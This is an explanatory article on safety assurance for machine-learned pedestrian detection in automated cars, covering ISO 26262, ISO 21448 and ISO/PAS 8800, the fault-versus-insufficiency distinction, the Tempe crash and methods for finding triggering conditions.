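# Safety assurance for learned perception in road vehicles: performance limits, triggering conditions and lost targets

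## Learned perception and the standards that cover it

Safety assurance for learned perception means arguing, with evidence, that a road vehicle that uses machine learning to detect other road users does so reliably enough for the risk to be acceptable. This is hard because the vehicle can fail to detect someone even when there is no faulty part to replace or line of code to correct. Suppose a car in automated mode strikes a pedestrian on an unlit road. Investigators find that the sensors, wiring and computer all meet their specifications and that the software has no bug. The recorded data show only that the car's object detector output nothing where the pedestrian stood, and the investigators get the same result when they replay the data through an identical car.

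ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), is an International Organization for Standardization (ISO) standard covering hazardous behavior in systems that are free of faults. The first cause listed in its introduction is "the inability of the function to correctly perceive the environment", and ISO adds that such causes matter particularly where a function uses machine learning.

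### From sensor to decision

Automated vehicles commonly use a mix of cameras, lidar and radar to perceive their surroundings. A camera records an image but does not measure distance directly. A lidar sends out laser pulses and times their echoes. Each echo strong enough to register becomes a point in space, and one sweep produces a cloud of these points. Radar works similarly with radio waves. It gives a coarser outline than lidar, but it measures speed directly and works better in rain and fog.

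This raw data does not identify pedestrians, so a detector has to find them. Today the detector is usually a neural network that developers train on recordings in which people have marked the objects. Training adjusts the network's internal numbers until its output matches the marks closely enough. Nobody writes down what a pedestrian looks like, so engineers have no definition to check the code against.

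For every frame (one image or one lidar sweep), the detector outputs a list of boxes, each with a label and a confidence score, typically between 0 and 1. The score is not necessarily a reliable probability, as boxes with a score of 0.8 may be correct more or less than 80% of the time. The system then drops boxes that score below a threshold. With a threshold of 0.5, it would drop a box around a real person that scored 0.42. A threshold of 0.4 would keep that box, but it would also keep any bush or litter bin mistaken for a person with a score of 0.41.

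A detector makes two basic kinds of error: a missed detection, where it outputs no matching box for a real object in a frame, and a false detection, where it outputs a box that matches no real object. For a given network, moving the confidence threshold usually reduces one kind of error and increases the other. The counts also depend on the rule for matching, often a minimum overlap between the box and the object's true outline, so the same output can be a hit under a lax rule and a miss under a strict one.

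Later processing of the boxes matters as much for safety. Hawkins (2025) describes the full process for a camera that detects traffic signs in *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*, a report for the British standards body BSI. Software first evens out the light in each image, removes noise and resizes it. It may also reject an image that is too dark or too noisy, which can put the vehicle into a safe state. The next step draws the boxes, defined by their corner coordinates, and a classifier labels each one. The results and data from other channels then go into an object database, which holds an estimated location and trajectory for every object of interest. The database has finite capacity, so it has to merge some objects and discard others. A decision component uses the database to command the brakes and steering.

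The planner works from the database and has no access to the camera image. If the pedestrian is missing from the database, the vehicle will not brake for her, however clearly she appears in the recording. Hawkins lists three ways the database can be wrong: an object may be missing, present in error, or in the wrong place. Each can create a hazard. Even a false stop sign is dangerous, because a car that stops for no visible reason may be hit from behind.

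An entry in such a database is a track, a running estimate that a particular object exists, with its position and velocity, which the tracker carries from frame to frame. If the system misses a pedestrian in a single frame, the tracker can bridge the gap by predicting where the pedestrian has gone. A car at 50 km/h covers about 14 metres in a second, so at ten frames a second it moves 1.4 metres between frames. After ten misses in a row, the car has covered 14 metres and the tracker may have deleted the track, which is called track loss. The rules for deletion differ from one tracker to another. A plain count of missed frames is therefore a poor measure of danger, because ten misses in a row may hide a person until it is too late to stop, whereas the same number scattered over a minute may do no harm.

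The chapters below use one example of this kind throughout. A lidar gets too few returns from a person ahead, the detector's scores fall below the threshold for several frames, and the vehicle loses the target although every component is working.

### Three documents

ISO 26262, on functional safety, is the oldest of the three relevant documents. It covers hazards caused by malfunctioning electrical and electronic systems. The first edition, published in November 2011, applied to passenger cars of up to 3,500 kilograms. The second, published in December 2018, extended the standard to all series-production road vehicles except mopeds. In the standard's model, a fault is an abnormal condition, such as a broken contact or a programming mistake. The fault appears as an error, which is a wrong value, and the error can lead to a failure, in which an element no longer does what its designers intended.

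Under ISO 26262, engineers rate each hazardous event on three scales. Severity runs from S0 (no injuries) to S3 (life-threatening to fatal injuries). Exposure, from E0 to E4, is how common the driving situations are in which the hazard could hurt someone. Controllability, from C0 to C3, is how hard it would be for a driver to prevent the injury. The worst combination, S3 with E4 and C3, gives the highest automotive safety integrity level, D. Each step down on any one scale lowers the level by one, through C and B to A. Engineers label events below A "quality management", meaning the manufacturer's ordinary quality procedures suffice.

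A fault that disables braking for pedestrians in town is graded S3 for severity, because the injury could be fatal, and E4 for exposure, because the situation arises constantly. In a vehicle without a driver, nobody can step in, so controllability is C3 and the level is D. If there is a driver at the wheel and most drivers could still brake in time, controllability improves to C2 and the level drops to C.

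The level fixes how much rigour the developers owe in guarding against the fault. It contains no figure for how many pedestrians a working detector may overlook. In its summary of the first edition, ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 1* (2011), the organisation excluded the "nominal performance" of systems altogether, even where separate performance standards exist, as they do for brakes. That is a reasonable division of labour for a brake, whose proper performance engineers know how to specify. For a learned detector it leaves out most of what is dangerous. Imagine two detectors, both free of faults, of which one finds 99 pedestrians in 100 and the other 80. They can carry the same integrity level. (Whether a trained network that overlooks one person in five really is "free of faults" is a matter of dispute.)

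ISO 21448 covers what ISO 26262 leaves out, the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF). The intended functionality is what the developers specify the vehicle function to do. ISO defines SOTIF as the absence of unreasonable risk due to hazards caused by functional insufficiencies, of which there are two kinds. An insufficiency of specification is a gap in what the developers specified, such as a missing requirement that the car respond to a person lying on the road. A performance insufficiency is a limit on what a fault-free element can do; for example, a lidar and detector together may be unable to pick out a dark coat at 70 metres. A triggering condition is a specific condition of the scenario that turns an insufficiency into hazardous behaviour.

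ISO 21448 applies to functions that depend on situational awareness from complex sensors and algorithms, from driver assistance at automation level 1 to full automation at level 5. It excludes cyberattacks, deliberate abuse and direct hazards of the technology, such as eye damage from a lidar beam. It also excludes airbags and stability control, because established methods exist for testing them. ISO's table assigning causes of accidents to standards lists the functional insufficiencies of AI-based algorithms under ISO 21448.

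ISO published *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2019) in January 2019 as a 54-page specification, then replaced it in June 2022 with the full standard, which is more than three times as long. According to ISO, the main changes were a wider scope that covers all levels of automation, revised definitions and a new clause on what the manufacturer must do once customers are using the function.

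The third document, ISO/PAS 8800, deals with artificial intelligence itself. Work on it began in September 2021, according to the German standards institute's project record, DIN's *Road vehicles*, and ISO published it in December 2024. For the parts of a vehicle that use AI, ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024) tailors ISO 26262 to cover malfunctions and extends ISO 21448 to cover functional insufficiencies. It adds a model of how errors in AI systems arise, a method for deriving safety requirements, and guidance on data sets, testing and operation. In one respect it is broader than ISO 21448, because it also covers an engine controller that uses AI to tune itself and perceives nothing outside the car.

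ISO/PAS 8800 does not set a permitted miss rate. ISO states in the introduction that the applications vary too much, and the technology changes too fast, for detailed requirements on safe products or processes. The document instead offers principles for building a project-specific safety argument, and it leaves the analysis of hazards and risks to vehicle-level work under the other standards. It focuses on machine learning, but ISO notes in the catalogue entry that it does not focus on the details of specific methods such as deep neural networks, which most current detectors use.

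### Rank and revision

A publicly available specification (PAS) ranks below an International Standard. ISO describes it as a quick, consensus-based response to an urgent market need. A PAS can last six years at most, after which ISO converts it into a standard or withdraws it. ISO/PAS 8800 reaches that limit in December 2030. ISO 21448 also began as a PAS and became a standard after about three and a half years.

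All three documents are under revision in late 2026. According to the register of the Serbian standards institute, ISO gave ISO/PAS 8800 the stage code 90.92 on 10 February 2026. ISO's *International harmonized stage codes* defines this code as "to be revised". The document remains in print. The register also lists two abandoned projects to revise it as a two-part specification.

A series of full International Standards seems to have taken their place. ISO recorded a proposal for the first part on 3 March 2026, and by 7 October 2026 the committee's work programme listed two projects, *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 1*, on definitions and concepts, and *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 2*, on general requirements. Part 2 is meant to apply to any AI technology, and later parts are planned to give more detailed requirements for particular methods, including machine learning. Those later parts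 may well matter most for a pedestrian detector. The vocabulary is also changing, from "output insufficiencies, systematic errors and random hardware errors" in the 2024 specification to just "AI errors" in the scope of the new series.

Both projects have only reached stage 20.00, the registration stage. Before publication, a project normally goes through a committee draft, a twelve-week ballot and a final vote. ISO/PAS 8800 took a little over three years from start to publication. At that pace the new parts would appear around the beginning of 2030, but this is a rough estimate because a full standard must pass more ballots than a specification.

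The second edition of ISO 21448 is somewhat further along. According to DIN, work began on 14 October 2025, and ISO began studying a working draft on 3 July 2026. The new edition's scope statement is identical to the 2022 one, perhaps because the committee is satisfied with the basic concepts or because nobody has updated the entry yet. DIN also records that work on a new edition of the ISO 26262 vocabulary began in October 2024. DIN's *Application of ISO PAS 8800 to automotive use cases* shows that a technical report on that subject has been in progress since June 2026, but technical reports set no requirements. For now, developers work with ISO 26262 from 2018, ISO 21448 from 2022 and ISO/PAS 8800 from 2024.

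### Operational design domain and assurance argument

The operational design domain (ODD) is the set of roads, weather, speeds and other conditions in which the developers intend the function to operate. An ODD might be motorways in daylight, without snow, at up to 100 km/h. The safety claim covers only the ODD, so a detector that fails in snow is not a problem if the function reliably stays off in snow. Restricting the function is one of the remedies in ISO 21448.

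An ODD is a coarse description, though, and can include "urban roads at night" without mentioning the dark coat at 70 metres. Hawkins therefore has developers start with an ODD that follows the structure of another standard, ISO 34503, and add detail during development as they learn which features of the surroundings affect the detector's output. They also need to describe the data that reach the network, such as the size and resolution of the images, because a different sensor produces a different input from the same street in the same weather.

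The assurance argument, also called a safety case, is a structured claim that the risk is acceptable, with its evidence and assumptions. For the running example, the top claim might be that the risk to pedestrians inside the ODD is acceptable. Narrower claims would support it, perhaps that the detector loses no more than a certain share of pedestrians within braking distance, and test results would support those. The assumptions deserve as much attention as the results. If the tests assumed dry roads and the ODD includes rain, the results don't support the claim in rain, however many dry kilometres were tested. Hawkins states at the outset that the argument for the sign detector covers only errors from functional insufficiencies, on the assumption that somebody else has dealt with hardware failures and with systematic faults in the computer that runs the network.

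## When a wrong detection is a fault and when it is a performance insufficiency

When a detector misses a pedestrian, the standard that applies depends on how ISO defines a few terms. ISO 26262 defines a fault as an abnormal condition, and malfunctioning behaviour as a failure or unintended behaviour of the system "with respect to its design intent". Engineers can apply these definitions only if they know what condition is normal and what behaviour was intended.

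ISO 26262 also separates failures by origin. Random hardware failures, such as a cracked solder joint, occur unpredictably during a part's life and follow a probability distribution. A systematic failure has a fixed cause, which developers can remove only by changing the design, manufacturing process, procedures or documentation. *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) points out that ISO 26262 deals with both kinds in hardware but only with systematic failures in software, which does not wear out.

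ISO 21448 (ISO, 2022) counts a "limitation of the technical capability" as a performance insufficiency only if it contributes to hazardous behaviour when a triggering condition activates it. Examples include limited sensor range, computing performance and actuation. The same test applies to an insufficiency of specification, such as the omission of an uncommon road sign.

Both definitions include hazard. A lidar that cannot detect a person 300 metres away has a limit, but if the car can stop in 40 metres, that limit is probably harmless and so not an insufficiency. ISO suggests the term "potential" insufficiency for a limit that engineers have not yet shown to be dangerous.

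ISO's 2021 draft used the older term "performance limitation". It also described an insufficient specification as "leading to" hazardous behaviour, whereas the published text uses "contributing to". The newer wording also covers elements that cause harm only in combination. If a pedestrian's dark coat at 70 metres makes the lidar detector output no box, ISO calls the missing box an output insufficiency. If the car then fails to brake for that reason alone, the detector has a single-point insufficiency. If the car fails to brake only when the radar also misses the pedestrian, the insufficiency is multiple-point.

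### The argument for a separate standard

The argument for covering missed detections in a separate standard starts from the scope of ISO 26262, which assumes that the intended functionality is safe and addresses departures from it. If developers build and train a network correctly and it still misses a pedestrian, the network has not departed from any written specification. On this argument, ISO 26262 does not cover the miss, so another standard must.

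The premise about ISO 26262 is accurate. ISO states it in nearly those words in the introduction to ISO 21448, and it is consistent with the older exclusion of nominal performance. ISO (2011) left out the nominal performance of systems including adaptive cruise control, which already depended on sensing the car ahead.

The claim that a miss departs from no specification is harder to defend. ISO defines the intended functionality at the level of the whole vehicle, where the specification probably includes something like "brake for pedestrians in the path". A car that does not brake for a pedestrian in its path has departed from that specification. But an ISO note describes intended behaviour as what the developer considers nominal given the inherent limits of the components and technology. On that reading, a miss caused by the inherent limits of lidar is part of the intended behaviour. The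 note gives no method for distinguishing an inherent limit from one that a better-trained network would not have had.

For the detector itself, everything depends on what the developers wrote:

- If they wrote nothing about people in dark coats, the miss departs from nothing.
- If they wrote that the detector shall find every pedestrian, every real detector is in breach, and the word "fault" no longer separates good ones from bad ones.
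- If they wrote that it shall find 99% of pedestrians within 70 metres, a single miss breaks no requirement, although a detector that finds only 95% does.

The same dependence appears outside the car industry. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) adopts a software engineering vocabulary in which a failure includes the inability to perform "within specified limits". The paper also warns that these terms vary in meaning across standards. In its vocabulary an error causes a fault, while ISO 26262 reverses the order.

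In 2017, before ISO had published anything on SOTIF, Rick Salay, Rodrigo Queiroz and Krzysztof Czarnecki argued in *An Analysis of ISO 26262* that a training set is necessarily an incomplete account of what a component should do. They contrasted this with ISO 26262, under which developers are expected to specify a component's behaviour and check each stage of the design against it. They recommended changes to ISO 26262, including a wider definition of hazard that would include harm without a malfunction, and fault-finding methods suited to machine learning. Someone who accepted both premises could therefore have extended ISO 26262 rather than written a second standard.

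### ISO's concession

In the introduction to ISO 21448, ISO accepts that the boundary is open to dispute: "One could interpret the functional insufficiencies addressed in this document as systematic faults". The 2021 draft contained the same sentence, but it called functional safety and SOTIF "distinct and complementary", while the published standard calls them only "complementary". The change may be only editorial, but it is consistent with accepting that the boundary is disputable.

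There is a strong case for treating wrong detections as systematic faults. A network's weights are part of its design, even though they are set by training rather than by an engineer. If the weights make the network miss a person in a dark coat, the same recording will normally produce the same miss every time, and only a design change will remove it. That is very close to the definition of a systematic failure. *A Survey on Failure Analysis and Fault Injection in AI Systems* (2024) takes this view for granted and counts algorithmic flaws, model design and poor training data among the sources of faults.

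*White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* argues that all machine-learning models are stochastic and so subject to random errors too. Chance does affect which examples the developers collect and how training begins. But once trained, the network in the car usually gives the same output for the same input, so a weakness that arose by chance is as repeatable as a programming mistake.

ISO separates faults from performance insufficiencies because they call for different measures. For systematic software faults, ISO 26262 prescribes measures such as design reviews, coding rules and tests that exercise every branch of the code. These work badly on a neural network because the program that runs it is mostly multiplication and addition. A handful of images may exercise every line without showing whether the network detects people in dark coats. Under ISO 21448, engineers instead look for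 conditions that trigger bad behaviour, then improve the sensors or restrict where the function may operate.

This is a good reason for a second set of measures, but the miss could still be a fault, because some faults take unusual methods to find. A better reply, which ISO does not make, would start from how repairing a program differs from repairing a detector. Correcting a wrong sign in a formula makes the program right in every case the formula covers, whereas retraining a detector on dark coats may cause it to miss more cyclists.

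Some misses also cannot be fixed by changing the network. If a pedestrian returns only two lidar points, and a signpost would return the same two, no choice of weights would let the network tell them apart using that sweep alone. It seems reasonable to call a miss a design error if another network, given the same points, would have found the pedestrian, and a performance insufficiency if none could. This test can only confirm design errors, because failing to build a better network does not prove that none exists.

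### Root causes in ISO/PAS 8800

ISO/PAS 8800 covers the risk from output insufficiencies, systematic errors and random hardware errors in AI elements, so a missed detection is within its scope whether an engineer calls it a fault or a performance insufficiency. The August 2024 draft has separate subclauses on the chain of cause and effect, root cause classes, and classifying errors by their effect on safety. This structure separates an output error from its cause. A missing bounding box could come from a flipped bit in memory, a bug in the code that resizes the image, or weights that fit the training data poorly. Engineers can record the same error in each case and then trace its cause.

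ISO 26262 still has a place in this scheme. The draft has one annex on the standard's gaps for machine learning, with adaptations of its parts on system and software development, and another on identifying software units inside a system built on neural networks. ISO (2024) notes in the introduction to the published document that ISO 26262 is sufficient by itself for some AI technology. For the rest, someone still has to assign each root cause to a class, because developers choose countermeasures based on the class.

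### Five cases on the boundary

A lidar covered in dirt may still meet its specification in every respect, so the blockage is not necessarily a fault, even though the sensor has stopped working properly. ISO lists a sensor blocked by ice, alongside leaving the ODD, as an example of something that can lead to hazardous behaviour and calls for a response from the driver. The ice or dirt is best treated as the triggering condition. The insufficiency is the lidar's inability to sense through it, or the lack of any means of detecting the blockage. If the car has a washer to clear the sensor and the washer's pump has burnt out, there is also a hardware fault.

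A misaligned lidar is closer to an ordinary fault. Suppose a knock in a car park turns it by half a degree. At 70 metres, its points land about 60 centimetres to one side, enough to make a pedestrian at the edge of the road appear to be on the pavement. This is a fault if the mounting specification allows only a tenth of a degree, because the condition is then abnormal. If the specification allows a full degree, the lidar is within tolerance and the specification is insufficient. Practice varies here too. Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues (2026), in *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features*, treat drifting sensor calibration as a source of functional insufficiencies.

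How to classify an error caused by mislabelled training data depends mainly on the instructions given to the labellers. If the instructions say that a person in a wheelchair is a pedestrian and the labellers marked such people as "other", they departed from a written requirement, and the result is a systematic fault in development. If the instructions never mention wheelchairs, the specification has a gap. Developers cannot easily show in either case that particular labels caused a particular miss, because every training example had some influence on the weights.

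Developers often train a network with 32-bit numbers and then compress it by rounding them to 8 bits so that it will run on the car's computer. The rounding might lower a real pedestrian's score from 0.51 to 0.49, below a threshold of 0.5. If a bug in the conversion tool caused this, it is a software fault. If the tool worked correctly, the loss of accuracy is a limit of the compressed network, much like the limited computing performance among ISO's examples. The 2024 draft of ISO/PAS 8800 has guidance on optimising a network's parameters for its target computer and analysing the resulting differences, which is useful in either case.

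The last case is clothing absent from the training set, such as a long reflective raincoat. *Safety-Related Systems in Road Vehicles with Artificial Intelligence*, an article by the testing and certification company UL Solutions, treats an object class missing from the training data as an insufficiency of specification. That seems right if nobody thought to include raincoats in the data requirements. But if the requirements listed them and the collection team forgot, the team made an error in carrying out the specification. If the training set includes plenty of raincoats and the network still misses them, the failure is a performance insufficiency.

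In most of these cases, the same network missing the same pedestrian can be a fault or an insufficiency, depending on what the developers specified beforehand. A company that specifies little will therefore have few faults and many insufficiencies. This is a weakness in the distinction, although ISO reduces the problem by making the company responsible for both.

### The crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test vehicle struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo with Uber's automated driving system and a human operator at the wheel. *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (US National Transportation Safety Board, 2019) reconstructs how the system classified her.

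| Seconds before impact | Classification | What the system expected or did |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (from radar) | Not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Other (from lidar) | Static, not in the car's path |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Static, not in the car's path |
| 3.9 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and other | Static, or travelling along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Static, not in the car's path |
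| 2.5 | Bicycle | Travelling along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Static, partly in the car's lane; planned to steer round it |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path; held back its response for one second |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | Sounded an alert and began to slow |

The system detected the pedestrian more than five seconds before the collision, when the car was about 110 metres away and travelling at about 71 km/h. But it never classified her as a pedestrian, and each time it changed its classification it stopped using her earlier positions to predict her path, even though they showed her moving steadily across the road. Without that history, the system treated an object classed as "other" as static, and might treat a vehicle or bicycle as following its lane.

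Uber had also added the one-second delay deliberately, so that the car would not brake violently for false alarms. If the car had started braking without the delay, when it was 1.2 seconds away from her, it would have hit her at very roughly 28 km/h, assuming hard braking of 7 metres per second squared. It actually hit her at about 63 km/h.

In its preliminary report of May 2018, the Board said that the self-driving system was operating normally and had logged no faults. Under the narrow reading of ISO 26262, this means there was no malfunction. The shifting classifications fit the definition of a performance insufficiency, with a person pushing a bicycle across a dark road as the triggering condition. The other problems fit insufficiency of specification better. The Board found that the design made no allowance for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. Discarding the tracking history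 was a design choice that the code carried out. Under the wider reading, that choice could reasonably be called a systematic fault.

The Board gave as the probable cause the operator's failure to watch the road because she was looking at her phone, and named Uber's inadequate safety risk assessment among the contributing factors. Under ISO 21448, her inattention is indirect misuse because it did not cause the system's behaviour but left nobody ready to correct it. ISO says that such cases typically involve two insufficiencies, one behind the dangerous behaviour and one in the means of preventing the misuse or catching it in time, and the Tempe crash fits that description well. ISO published its first SOTIF document ten months after the crash.

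### What depends on the category

The evidence developers must produce depends on how a wrong detection is classified. For dangerous random hardware failures, ISO 26262 sets a target rate below one per 100 million hours of operation at the highest integrity level, D, and below one per 10 million hours at level C. The second edition updated the target values for hardware architecture (ISO, 2018). The standard sets no target rate for systematic faults, which developers must instead address with the rigour required at the relevant integrity level.

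Neither gives a miss rate. If a car meets ten pedestrians an hour and its detector loses one in every thousand, it loses someone every 100 hours on average. That is a million times the rate of dangerous hardware failures allowed at level D. Most of those losses may be harmless because the person is on the pavement or the tracker recovers in time. But no hardware target limits them, and calling them systematic faults would only require the developers to follow a more rigorous process.

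When the analysis under ISO 26262 gives a component only a "quality management" rating rather than an integrity level, some developers conclude that it has no bearing on safety. Abbaspour and colleagues at the chip maker Qualcomm argue that this is a mistake. Their example is hands-off driving, a function that steers the car on certain motorways while the driver remains responsible. Perception software checks whether the car is on a suitable road. In their scenario, the software mistakes a similar road nearby for the motorway. The car offers the function, the driver accepts, and the car leaves its lane and hits something.

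Under ISO 26262 they rate the unintended activation S2 for severity, E2 for exposure and C2 for controllability, which gives quality management. Their SOTIF analysis gives the same severity and controllability but does not filter by exposure, so any hazard with severity and controllability above zero goes on to an assessment of the remaining risk. This is the most convincing part of the paper. With the same severity and controllability, an exposure of E3 would have given integrity level A and E4 level B. The component therefore has no integrity level partly because the situation is rare, which lowers the risk but does not remove the hazard.

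The example shows less about how dangerous such components are. Abbaspour and colleagues assume "for the purposes of this discussion" that the remaining risk exceeds the acceptance criterion, and they report no measurements. The safety requirements they derive are also illustrative, and they are hard to reconcile. One requires at least 99% correct classifications of whether the car is on a permitted road, with no more than one false classification in ten hours. Another requires a new confidence score at least five times a second. Five scores a second is 180,000 in ten hours, so if each counts as a classification, 99% accuracy would still allow 1,800 errors.

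## Triggering conditions and how they are found

*Analysis of Functional Insufficiencies and Triggering Conditions to Improve the SOTIF* (2024) defines a triggering condition, in simplified wording, as one that initiates a system reaction contributing to hazardous behaviour. For example, a car whose detector cannot find people in heavy rain may drive through a dry summer without trouble, until rain exposes the weakness. ISO's 2019 specification used the term "triggering events", according to *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (2021). "Condition" is probably the better word, because darkness or a bend in the road can last for kilometres without anything happening.

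People use the term "triggering condition" loosely. FAME's *Triggering condition* (2024), an entry in a public taxonomy for automated driving, gives the example of an emergency braking system that mistakes a road sign for the vehicle ahead and brakes. Under ISO's definition, the triggering condition would be the sign, or something about how it looks, and the mistake and the braking would be its results.

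### From heavy rain to an injury

Suppose a car at 50 km/h approaches a pedestrian who is standing in its lane 50 metres ahead. On a dry night its lidar would get 20 returns from her. Heavy rain weakens the laser pulses, so it gets five, and the detector needs about eight to output a box. (The numbers are invented.) ISO's causal model, which Czarnecki and Kuwajima (2023), in *STEAM & MoSAFE*, set out in detail, divides what happens next into steps:

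1. The triggering condition is the heavy rain, together with the pedestrian at that distance.
2. It activates a performance insufficiency, the detector's inability to find a person from fewer than eight returns.
3. The detector outputs no box, frame after frame.
4. The car does not brake, which is the hazardous behaviour.
5. There is somebody in the lane to hit. Hazardous behaviour in a situation where it can do harm is a hazardous event.
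6. The car injures her, unless she jumps aside or a driver brakes in time.

The chain from triggering condition to harm can be interrupted at any step. If the radar detects the pedestrian, the car brakes despite the missing bounding box. If she is on the pavement and stays there, the car does not need to brake. A single missed frame is usually harmless too, because the car can compensate by braking slightly harder afterwards.

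Czarnecki and Kuwajima count the missed object as part of the triggering condition, so "heavy rain" is shorthand for heavy rain plus a person at a certain distance. They also classify conditions by whether they affect what the sensors receive and whether they affect the harm that the hazardous behaviour can do. An obstacle in the lane affects both. For a car with a camera, the obstacle's colour affects only the image, and road grip affects only the harm. They require a triggering condition to affect the system's input, so road grip does not count as one for such a car.

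Heavy rain reduces lidar returns and makes the road slippery. *Triggering Conditions Analysis and Use Case for Validation of ADAS/ADS Functions* (Expósito Jiménez, Martin and colleagues, 2023) lists it as a triggering condition for an emergency brake only because wet asphalt lengthens the stopping distance. Czarnecki and Kuwajima would not count a slippery road as a triggering condition unless the sensors picked it up. ISO's definition seems to allow it, since ISO gives limited actuation as an example of a performance insufficiency. The disagreement matters for testing because a test on a wet track after the rain has stopped covers the effect of rain on braking but not on the lidar, although the test report might list "rain" as covered for both.

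### Condition, insufficiency and operational design domain

A condition is a triggering condition only for a particular system. The eight-return limit is a property of the car, and a car with a better lidar might easily find the pedestrian in the same rain. *Analysis of Functional Insufficiencies and Triggering Conditions to Improve the SOTIF* gives the example of a car whose radar has too narrow a field of view. The narrow view does not matter on a straight road, but a bend with a slower vehicle ahead activates the insufficiency, and the radar detects that vehicle late.

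Some writers blur the distinction between an insufficiency and the condition that triggers it. In *Model Based System Analysis Techniques to Determine Propagation Paths of Functional Insufficiencies*, a doctoral thesis written with the supplier Bosch, Adee (2023) writes that triggering conditions "lead to" insufficiencies, with severe weather inducing a missed detection. This wording implies that the car has no insufficiency until the weather turns severe. ISO's model is more useful to engineers because it treats the insufficiency as present all along, so they can look for it and repair it in dry weather.

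The developers choose where the ODD ends. They might allow the function to run in rain of up to 10 millimetres an hour. If the detector starts losing pedestrians at 6, the triggering condition lies inside the ODD, and they have to improve the detector or lower the limit. If it detects pedestrians reliably up to 15, the triggering condition lies well outside the ODD. Lowering the limit to 5 solves the problem in the first case only if the car can measure how hard it is raining. Otherwise it will keep driving in rain that no safety claim covers.

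Expósito Jiménez and colleagues instead use the ODD as a baseline. They define one with clear weather and dry asphalt, then add snow, fog and rain to see what goes wrong. This is a sensible way to run an experiment, but the conditions they find all lie outside the ODD.

### Methods that start from what experts know

An annex of ISO 21448 lists scenario factors to start from, and the standard refers developers to several methods of analysis. The simplest is to go through the list. Expósito Jiménez and colleagues built a database from this annex and a British standard. It runs from broad categories to narrow ones, for example from environmental conditions through weather and snow to heavy snow. They applied it to a test robot with four lidars and an emergency brake, adding one condition at a time so they could tell what caused any problem.

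The team defined heavy snow as visibility below 500 metres with more than 5 millimetres of precipitation an hour. By their formula, the robot needs about 40 metres to stop from 50 km/h, including one second to react. If snow cuts the range of the lidars to 30 metres, the robot cannot stop in time for a stationary object. The team rated the severity S2 and the exposure E1 and proposed adding radar. Their analysis of heavy fog identified the opposite hazard, because the lidars might detect the fog as an obstacle and the robot might brake unnecessarily. The team based these ratings on discussion with experts and developers. The method is quick and easy to check, but it can find only triggering conditions that are on the list or that a participant thinks of.

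An ontology is a more formal version of the list. It defines the things that can appear in a scenario, their properties and the relations between them, so that software can generate test cases. *Safety of the Intended Functionality Concept Integration into a Validation Tool Suite* (2023) describes adding potential triggering conditions to an ontology. For the running example, an engineer would add a rain rate to "weather", generate cases at 0, 5, 10 and 20 millimetres an hour, and compare the detector's results in rain with those in the dry. If the results worsen only from 10 upwards, rain is confirmed as a triggering condition, with a threshold between 5 and 10. According to the paper, the real world contains an infinite number of potential triggering conditions, too many to enter by hand.

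System-theoretic process analysis works backwards from a controller action that would be dangerous in some situation to its possible causes. *Identifikation auslösender Umstände von SOTIF-Gefährdungen durch systemtheoretische Prozessanalyse* (Graubohm, Loba and colleagues, 2023) applies it to the search for triggering conditions. Adee works through an example from ISO 21448. The dangerous action is that a motorway pilot gives no brake command when a collision is imminent. Poor information about an obstacle's position and speed makes it wrongly calculate that no collision is coming. The analyst then lists what could spoil that information.

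The list in the example includes a badly mounted sensor, a blocked sensor and a message delayed by a busy data bus. Only the blocked sensor can be a condition of the scenario, if mud or ice blocked it. The other two are problems in the car itself. The method is good at tracing a bad command back through the system, but the analyst still has to sort the causes it produces and think of conditions such as rain herself.

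Cause trees, which ISO adapted from the fault trees of older safety engineering, put an unwanted event at the top and its possible causes underneath. Causes are joined by OR gates, where any one cause is enough, or AND gates, where all must be present. Suppose a detector misses a car only when it is raining and the road is wet. Rain nearly always wets the road, so if it rains for 10% of driving time and the road is wet for 15%, both conditions hold for close to 10% of driving time. Calculating the AND gate as if the two were independent gives 1.5%, about a seventh of the true figure.

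One of Adee's main objections to using cause trees for public roads is that they assume causes are independent, though he notes that engineers can add correction factors. He also objects that events in the tree are either on or off, whereas light and rain vary continuously, and that an AND gate makes its result certain once all the causes are present. But the same strong light may make a detector miss a car on one occasion and not on the next. The criticism is fair when cause trees are used for calculation, but they may still be worth the effort as a way of getting a team to write down its assumptions.

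### Learning the effect of known conditions from lidar data

A Bayesian network deals with several of these problems. It is a diagram of variables joined by arrows, in which each variable has a table giving its probabilities for every combination of values of the variables that point to it. *Systematic Modeling Approach for Environmental Perception Limitations in Automated Driving* (Adee, Gansch and Liggesmeyer, 2021) describes a network in which experts drew the arrows and the researchers filled in the tables from recordings.

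The test car had four lidars at the corners of its roof and a neural network trained to detect other cars. It recorded mostly on motorways near Stuttgart. People had labelled each car's true position, and the researchers counted a car as missed if no detection matched that position. They ignored anything more than 140 metres ahead or behind, or more than 50 metres to either side.

Two lidar experts chose the variables. Occlusion, meaning that another object hides the car, had four states: fully visible, partly occluded, largely occluded and unknown. Truncation meant that part of the car was outside the sensor's view, and reflection meant light reflected from the road. Arrows ran from all three to the missed detection. Arrows also ran from weather to the state of the road (wet or dry) and to illumination, and from these two to reflection, so in this model weather can affect misses only through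 reflections. That is a strange choice for a lidar, because rain also weakens the pulses in the air.

The researchers filled in the tables by counting. If the recordings contained 200 cars that were largely occluded, not truncated and free of reflections, and the detector missed 120 of them, the entry for a miss would be 120/200, or 0.6. They did this separately for each cell of a grid around the car, 20 metres long and 10 metres wide, and drew the results as maps.

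The detector missed fewer cars close by than far away, and slightly more in front and to the right than elsewhere. It missed largely occluded cars much more often than fully visible ones. Reflections made little difference, and truncated cars were too rare to support a conclusion. The miss rate was only slightly higher in rain than in sunshine, which Adee attributes in the thesis to the rain in the recordings being light. He still proposes restricting the function in heavy rain, but this recommendation has to rest on other people's measurements.

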